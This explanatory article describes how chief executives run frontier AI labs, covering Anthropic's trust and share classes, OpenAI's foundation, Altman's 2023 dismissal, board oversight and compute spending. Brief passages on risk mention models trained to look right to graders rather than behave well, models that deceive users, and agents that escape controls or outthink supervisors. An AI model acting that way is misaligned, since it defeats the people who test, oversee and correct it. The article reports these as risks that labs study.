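# The job of chief executive at a frontier AI lab, and how it differs from leading other technology companies

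## What a frontier AI lab is and who runs one

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are independent companies. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs its own lab, and xAI, which makes the Grok models, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. China has several labs close to the frontier, including DeepSeek.

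Like other chief executives, the heads of these labs raise money, hire people, choose products and report to a board. They also decide how fast to develop a technology that several of them have described as a possible cause of human extinction, and when to release each new version to the public. How much of this each of them can decide alone depends on who owns their lab and who can dismiss them.

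### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and it can lose that status within months as more capable ones appear. It is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, rather than from rules written by programmers as in older software. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. The same model can write software, summarise a contract or work through a long task as an "agent", using a computer and taking actions without a person approving each step.

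Training a model and running it for customers both require compute, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The cost keeps the number of frontier labs small. Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. When the company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, enough to pay for about a fifth of those leases. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this was the largest sum ever raised in such a sale.

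The work begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This can occupy a large cluster of chips for months. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, people and other AI models grade its answers, and developers train it on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems or code that has to run. Reinforcement learning then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

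Training doesn't give developers a readable list of what the model has learned, so they have to test it. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it deceives its users, and whether people can get around its safeguards. Most frontier labs publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require, and who makes the decisions. After testing, the lab may release the model, limit it to selected customers, train it further, or keep it in-house.

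A lab can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Or it can publish the weights, as DeepSeek has done and Meta did with its Llama models. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter the model, and the lab cannot recall it.

These stages increasingly overlap, because AI systems now do part of the work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits recursive self-improvement for the lab's recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Google released four versions of Gemini within about 50 days in the autumn of 2026, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), by 财联社, a Chinese financial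 news agency. That schedule leaves less time to test each version, unless testing speeds up too. Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would never give up human supervision entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

### Why its makers call the technology dangerous

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Pillay's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* collects this and similar remarks, including Musk's estimate in early 2025 that AI has a 20% chance of annihilating humanity.

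The two main fears are misuse and loss of control. A sufficiently capable model could help a government or a small group to create new weapons of mass destruction, or to break into the computers that control a nuclear arsenal. Control could be lost because training rewards behaviour that looks right to the person or system grading it, which does not guarantee that the model will behave the same way in situations nobody tested. Such an error produces a bad answer in a chatbot, but could be impossible to correct in an agent that plans, acts on its own and outthinks the people supervising it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Pillay that losing control is the default outcome of building such machines.

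Other company heads have emphasized different risks. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that the danger lies in concentrating AI among a few parties, and that it is safest when many have it.

Anthropic repeated its warning in the prospectus it filed before selling shares, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the sentence alone is weak evidence of what management believes. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that the company plays down both the danger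 and its own willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic calls its decision to build powerful AI "a calculated bet" in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). The company argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei has said that building too fast could lead humanity to lose control, while building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win.

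The argument depends heavily on the word "regardless". If a less careful rival would simply take the place of a lab that stayed out, taking part is defensible. But each lab that takes part also puts pressure on the others, which helps create the race it cites as its reason for joining. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI director, told Pillay of several cases in which AI teams had to skip steps to launch before a competitor. That is some evidence that the pressure affects safety work, though Toner did not name the companies.

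### Who appoints a chief executive, and what the law asks of one

In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the board of directors, usually at a yearly meeting. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them at any time. It also approves the company's largest decisions. The chief executive runs the business, appoints the other managers and often sits on the board, as Amodei does at Anthropic. Shareholders who dislike a decision cannot simply order the chief executive to reverse it; their main remedy is to elect different directors.

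A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive is less effective when employees and investors side with the executive. OpenAI's board, then a non-profit board with no shareholders to elect it, fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

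Directors and senior managers owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. It consists of a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to use their position for private gain at the company's expense. Judges in Delaware, the legal home of Anthropic and many other large US companies, seldom second-guess a decision made in good faith by informed directors with no personal stake in it. The head of an ordinary company can therefore delay a product on safety grounds by arguing that a disaster would ruin the business. It is much harder to justify a sacrifice that benefits the public but brings shareholders no eventual return.

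A public benefit corporation removes part of that difficulty. It is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the law requires its directors to balance that purpose against other interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must weigh its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for "the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business took the same legal form in October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that some investors may value the shares of such a company lower.

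However, the requirement does little to restrain a reckless chief executive. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and it protects directors who balance them on an informed and disinterested basis. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public who thinks a lab is endangering humanity has no claim under these rules. The form does still give legal cover to a chief executive who wants to be cautious.

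### Three kinds of post

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which he co-founded. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, and still held that post on 1 December 2026, when *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reported on his appearance at an Amazon conference. Both labs are independent, with no parent company, so the chief executive can make the final decision to release a model. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group of experts reviews the risks and makes a recommendation, and then Altman or someone he designates decides. The board does not have to vote first, although one of its committees can halt the release.

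A chief executive with this kind of independence still faces pressure from investors. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. Whether a chief executive can follow that rule will become clear only when doing so hurts the business. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) similarly advises Anthropic's investors to find out whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Amodei also shares control of Anthropic. He and his six co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the directors.

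The head of a frontier lab may run a unit of a larger company, as Hassabis did at Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. He then became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, a change announced that day (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

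Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, which would include choices such as tuning some of the autumn's models for speed and others for deeper research. Alphabet, the parent company, controls the budget. It planned to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026, and its market value fell by nearly $500 billion in a single day in October when investors became alarmed, according to 财联社. Pichai has to answer to investors for that. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until August, left to co-found a public benefit corporation because, he said, a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that may not be in the company's purest financial interests.

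Some labs are part of a larger group run by its controlling owner. Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and holds a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Musk runs SpaceX, which has been listed since June 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the special voting shares of Anthropic's founders with the two men's arrangements.

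An owner with most of the votes chooses the directors who are supposed to supervise him. Zuckerberg could therefore commit Meta to publishing the weights of its models without risking his job, even though many in the industry thought the policy dangerous, and he can drop it just as safely. Other shareholders cannot outvote him, but they can sell their shares, or sue if they believe he has breached his fiduciary duty.

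Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek combines features of these posts, since he both leads and controls an independent lab. Griessel (2026), in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*, explains that Liang launched the company in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer. It had no outside investors for three years, and when it raised money from others in 2026, Liang led the round himself. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, found that the deal strengthened Liang's hold on the company and that he had repeatedly told investors he would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Few heads of labs could set such terms for their investors. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026), the size of the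 stake he has kept separates him from his counterparts in Silicon Valley.

Hassabis said in February 2025, while he still ran DeepMind, that the people leading this technology carry a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much". In all of these posts, the work comes down to much the same tasks:

- answering to a board and to the people who control it
- raising money and buying compute
- deciding whether to release a model
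- setting the pace of development and keeping the lab's promises about safety
- leading researchers who can leave for a rival or object in public
- speaking in public and dealing with governments
- responding when a model does harm, and answering for it in law

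## Answering to a board and to the people who control it

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the power to choose the board lies elsewhere. At Anthropic it belongs to a trust and a group of founders, and at OpenAI to a non-profit foundation. At Google, Meta and SpaceX it belongs to shareholders with extra votes.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate control of the company from ownership of it. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 and Lichtenberg describe them as follows:

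| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while the F share exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | A company that seven founders own, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
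| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can have up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four trustees were in office in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, is a Harvard physicist.

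Anthropic gave the trust its power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original plan, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The board had grown to seven members by April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and the directors they had chosen became a majority. Kingston, a professor of business ethics who has followed the trust, answered "kinda" to the question of whether Anthropic had kept its promise of a trust-elected majority.

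That majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, reports that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The board then had three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months, Dario Amodei could therefore have decided any even split between the trust's directors and the others.

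### The vote to remove Anthropic's chief executive

Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Anthropic's governance body could dismiss him at any time (Sina, *AI巨头CEO自曝：公司治理机构可随时解雇我*, 2026). The trustees have no authority over management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so in practice a dismissal would take two steps. The trustees choose directors, who choose the chief executive.

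Delaware's default rule allows a board to act by a simple majority of the directors at a meeting, as long as more than half of the full board attends. A company can require more votes in its charter or bylaws. Under the default rule, the trust's four directors on a full board of seven could dismiss the chief executive over the objections of the other three. If one of the four refused, the trustees could replace that director and the board could vote again.

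An empty board seat makes it harder for the trust's directors to remove Amodei. If six directors attend and only three vote in favour, the motion fails. Amodei's conflict of interest would bar him from using his casting vote to save his job, but the trust's directors would still need a fourth vote. They could win by three to two only if he stayed out of the meeting.

The founders cannot vote out the trust's directors, but they can elect the other three and decide most questions that go to shareholders. Dario Amodei does not control the founders' F share alone. The company that holds it belongs to him, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. While all seven remain in the group, he needs three of the others for a majority. If no majority agrees on how to vote, the F share follows the split among Class A shareholders, so the public's votes decide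 the matter.

The arrangement gives the founders far more influence than their financial stakes would. Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). All seven founders in the group have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which would not reduce their votes. Ben Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic still considers him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

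### Whether founders and employees can override the trust

Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The F share carries no vote on the trust's directors, so the two groups would presumably have to change the company's rules rather than win an ordinary board election. Employees would take part through their Class E shares. The founders cannot overrule the trust without the employees' consent, which limits the founders' power.

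A board's power to dismiss the chief executive is a weaker limit if employees tend to side with the chief executive. If the directors appointed by Anthropic's trust dismissed Amodei for releasing a model too early, and the other founders wanted him back, the outcome would depend on thousands of people he had led, whose savings were partly in Anthropic's shares.

The older rules, as Anthropic described them when it announced the trust in 2023, let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that an activist investor could buy enough shares to reach that majority, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen. They also noted that Amazon and Google owned large stakes. The new share classes largely remove that danger, because the two companies' Class N shares have no ordinary votes and nobody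 can buy a majority on the stock market. But they do so by giving the founders a power that the trustees were partly meant to check.

Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) describes a version of the filing in which Anthropic justifies its trust in the founders by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may well be true of the present seven, but it is the company's own judgement of the people who run it.

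### Committees, and what happens when the founders leave

Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, treats it as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. Such companies are exempt from some of the exchange's usual rules, including the one that calls for an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister, helps him run the company and chairs the board. She therefore helps to lead the body that supervises him and to select some of its members. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and one of the trust's directors, is lead independent director, a post that companies often create when the chair is not independent. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sit on the board's safety and risk committee.

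The founders lose their share of control once the group has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days. Directors then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This slows a hostile takeover, but it also makes directors less responsive to shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the founders' share ends. A future chief executive might therefore have much more to fear from the trustees than Amodei does.

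### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns about 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors, through special governance rights that do not depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company after the restructuring of October 2025 but could not elect any directors. If the Foundation wanted a new chief executive, it could ask the commercial board to appoint one and replace any directors who refused.

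The Foundation owes these powers partly to state officials. California's attorney general supervises charities in the state, and OpenAI needed both California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. In a memorandum of understanding with California, OpenAI confirmed that the Foundation controls the commercial board. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors must balance mission and shareholder interests even on these questions.

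The memorandum also covers the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker explains. Altman still makes the first decision on a release, but he cannot lawfully ignore an order to stop. If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could take it to court. No public official can go to court in this way to back Anthropic's trustees.

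Many of the same people sit on both boards, which is the agreement's weak point. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law at Loyola Law School, thinks the agreement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mostly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Such a director might have to overrule, on behalf of the foundation, a decision that he or she had approved for the business.

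OpenAI has kept two people partly outside this overlap. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, is a director of the Foundation only. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the commercial board without a vote. He once led research at OpenAI on aligning language models and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Both men can follow the business closely without owing a duty to its shareholders, but they have only two votes on the Foundation's board.

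### Labs inside larger companies

The head of Google DeepMind does not answer to a separate board. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab's daily operations when Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive in August 2026. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, who can replace him as he could any other senior manager. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the votes that elect it. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure of its own that would give it more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

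Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX are controlling owners who choose their own directors, so neither has to fear being dismissed by them. Zuckerberg can dismiss the people who lead Meta's AI work. Musk's AI company, xAI, began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, before it became part of SpaceX. No one inside either company has the formal power to stop a release that its owner wants, though both men can still be restrained by courts, regulators, lenders and the staff they need to keep.

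### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's old board is the only one at a frontier lab to have fired its chief executive in a public fight. It had six members, and no investor had a seat. Three members worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

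On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned within hours. In a public statement, the board said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered it in doing its job, but gave no examples. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

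On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or anything to do with finances or safety, and called it a breakdown in communication. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been preparing to buy shares from employees in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many of the staff stood to lose a great deal of money. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend that could have put Amodei in charge of both companies, but no merger took place.

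Altman went back to the office on Sunday, wearing a visitor's badge, to negotiate, but the talks failed. By then Murati had sided with him, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned, and they said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

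The directors gave in late on Tuesday 21 November and agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. In return, Altman agreed to come back without a seat on the board and to accept an outside review.

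### The review, and what directors have said since

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The lawyers found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They thought that the board had been within its rights, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also criticised the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important partners, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

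The new directors commissioned the review and released only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the complaints against Altman.

Toner gave her own account in May 2024 on the TED AI Show, a podcast. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had in some cases lied to it. She said directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

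Sutskever's October 2025 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI supports part of Toner's account. He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Murati. He had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year, but he described the process as rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

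These accounts do not fully contradict the review, but they make the official explanation look too narrow. A board that cannot believe what its chief executive says about safety has a safety problem, even if no particular product prompted the dismissal.

### Legal power and practical power

The dismissal was legally valid. Four of six directors voted for it, and no court overturned it. The board lost because OpenAI could not operate without its employees, who were free to leave. Microsoft could offer them jobs and computing power, and it already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. If the employees had left, the directors might have kept little more than the company's name and legal mission.

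A board might still be able to remove a popular chief executive, because these directors made their own position much worse. They gave staff no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, and they had not secured the support of the interim chief executive they chose. Within a day, a senior manager had ruled out the explanations for his removal that were most likely to persuade people. A board that published a specific finding, such as a concealed test result, might keep enough of the staff to survive, though no frontier lab's board has tried this.

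The incentives that defeated the board have grown since then. Anthropic's employees own shares that trade on a stock exchange, and would see the price fall within minutes of a dismissal. Rival labs pay heavily for experienced researchers. Anthropic's trustees should assume that a chief executive they dismissed could join another company by the end of the week and take much of his old team with him.

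### Whether the newer structures would hold

One argument for these arrangements is that they limit investors' power. If an ordinary listed company delayed a profitable product, shareholders could campaign to replace its directors. At Anthropic, public shareholders cannot succeed in this while the founders vote together, and at OpenAI they cannot elect directors at all. This gives both chief executives more freedom to be careful. The labs have also corrected some of the faults of 2023. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, can stop a single release without dismissing anybody, which is a much easier decision for a director.

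Protection from investors does not guarantee caution, though, because the same votes would protect a founder who had become reckless. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that giving five trustees such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which could either preserve the mission or weaken the trust's independence.

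Critics have several other reasons to think the trust is weak. The agreement that governs it was still secret in early October 2026, and loops argues that Anthropic should publish it, along with a separate voting agreement that may limit which directors the trustees can appoint. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers support this view, since none of the four became known for AI safety research, although the prospectus lists it first among the expertise trustees should have. The long vacancy on the board also suggests that the trustees were in no hurry to use their main power.

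Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees' job as dealing with long-range questions and extreme events. For instance, they are meant to make sure that managers have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. The company never expected them to take part in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, which offers an answer to the complaint that they rarely intervene. The trustees can also use advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, to press their directors to object.

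This is a reasonable division of labour, but the trustees depend on others to warn them that an extreme event is coming. They also need a working majority on the board when it comes, so their emergency power is of little use if the deciding seat is empty.

There are few past examples to set against these doubts. In a Harvard Law School paper reported on by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter identify only three for-profit companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. They are Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. The board had a contract, but Unilever controlled the money and the managers' jobs. The two sides ended up in court, and Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the ice cream maker's chief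 executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism.

Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position than Ben & Jerry's independent board because they elect most of the directors of the company itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, still expects the share sale to put the structure under growing pressure. Outsiders may not see the effects of that pressure. As Aprill observes, companies have to publish very little about how they govern themselves, and a quiet board may be either well informed or easily led.

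### Keeping a board informed

Directors learn most of what they know about a lab from its chief executive, but Delaware courts expect them to arrange other sources of information too. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries to go ahead after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The shareholder who sued argued that the board had no regular way of hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior managers have a similar duty, including a duty to report serious warning signs to the board. At a frontier lab, comparable risks would surely include a model with dangerous capabilities, a theft of weights, and an agent that escapes its controls.

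The chief executive should therefore report failed safety tests and security breaches to the board as regularly as revenue, and should tell it about a major release early enough for directors to object. The head of safety and the company's top lawyer should be able to speak to directors without the chief executive present. The chief executive should also disclose in writing any personal investments related to the lab's business. Anthropic must also give its trustees the advance notice that its charter requires. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano need the same papers as the directors whose meetings they attend.

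Directors can check what a chief executive tells them by asking for the supporting documents. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three contested features of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. A mistake like this can be innocent, but if it happens repeatedly, directors can no longer rely on anything they have not checked themselves.

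Other warning signs come from the staff. Sutskever sent his memo to the outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak and that Altman would find a way to make the complaints vanish. When senior people will criticise the chief executive only in secret, the ordinary reporting lines have failed. It is also a bad sign if directors learn of launches from the news, or if two of them find that they have heard different stories.

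A chief executive may also try to change who sits on the board. Toner said that Altman tried to push her off it in the autumn of 2023, after she co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Chief executives have a legitimate interest in who supervises them, and many suggest candidates. But if they remove the directors who ask for the paperwork, the board is less likely to discover problems such as two of the three approvals being missing.

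## Raising money and buying computing power

Compute is usually the largest purchase a chief executive asks the board to approve, and the hardest to reverse. A lab can withdraw a weak product within days, but once it signs a contract for a data centre it has to keep paying, in some cases for 20 years.

### Why labs buy compute before they know the demand

Before a lab can install its chips, someone has to find a site, secure electricity and construct a building. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), but its customers do not commit that far ahead. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1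 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

The chief executive therefore has to guess how much compute customers will need in a year or two, and how much the researchers will need to build the next models. Past sales are a poor guide because sales can grow so quickly. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

A lab can limit the risk by committing in stages. Buildings and power take longest, so the lab signs for those first and chooses the chips later. Anthropic describes its strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). It runs its models on four families of chips, so a building it leases today can take whichever kind is available when construction finishes. A lab can also negotiate the right to cancel. For example, Anthropic may cancel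 any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but it cannot cancel simply because it no longer needs the chips.

Staging does less to reduce the risk on electricity. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years and will outlast several generations of chips, while its leases for Broadcom's equipment run for five. Some of the sites will burn natural gas, and Anthropic has agreed to bear the fuel cost with no upper limit.

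### How a lab divides one purchase

A lab uses compute for experiments, for the long training runs that produce its finished models, and for serving users. Many chips can do all three jobs, so managers can reassign them after they arrive. If a new model is unexpectedly popular, researchers may have to give up chips so the lab can serve customers.

The final training run takes a smaller share of compute spending than outsiders might expect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Roughly $2 billion of this went on running models for users, and most of the rest went on experiments and other research rather than the final training of released models.

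Anthropic's accounts suggest a similar balance. It spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub, while Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If the two figures are comparable, serving customers took a little over a quarter of the total. Kahn's figure for research computing and infrastructure, $9.7 billion, is higher than that total, so it probably includes other costs.

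A frontier lab divides its chips between serving customers, which brings in money immediately, and research, which brings in none until there is a better model to sell. A chief executive can raise the next quarter's profit by taking compute from researchers, but the lab will be weaker a year later. Safety researchers draw on the same supply, and they are more vulnerable to these cuts than most because their work may never produce anything to sell.

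The head of Google's AI lab does not sign these contracts, but has to compete for chips with the company's outside customers. One of the largest is Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini.

### Anthropic's revenue, cash and commitments

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up about 47% on the second. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $9.86 billion that quarter, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, compute had cost more than the company's total revenue. By the end of October 2026, revenue was running at about $81 billion a year.

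The company also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but little of that money left the company. Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that most of the $80 billion loss in the first half came from convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, accounting rules required Anthropic to record a larger liability. In the same six months, it took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent. On 30 September, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

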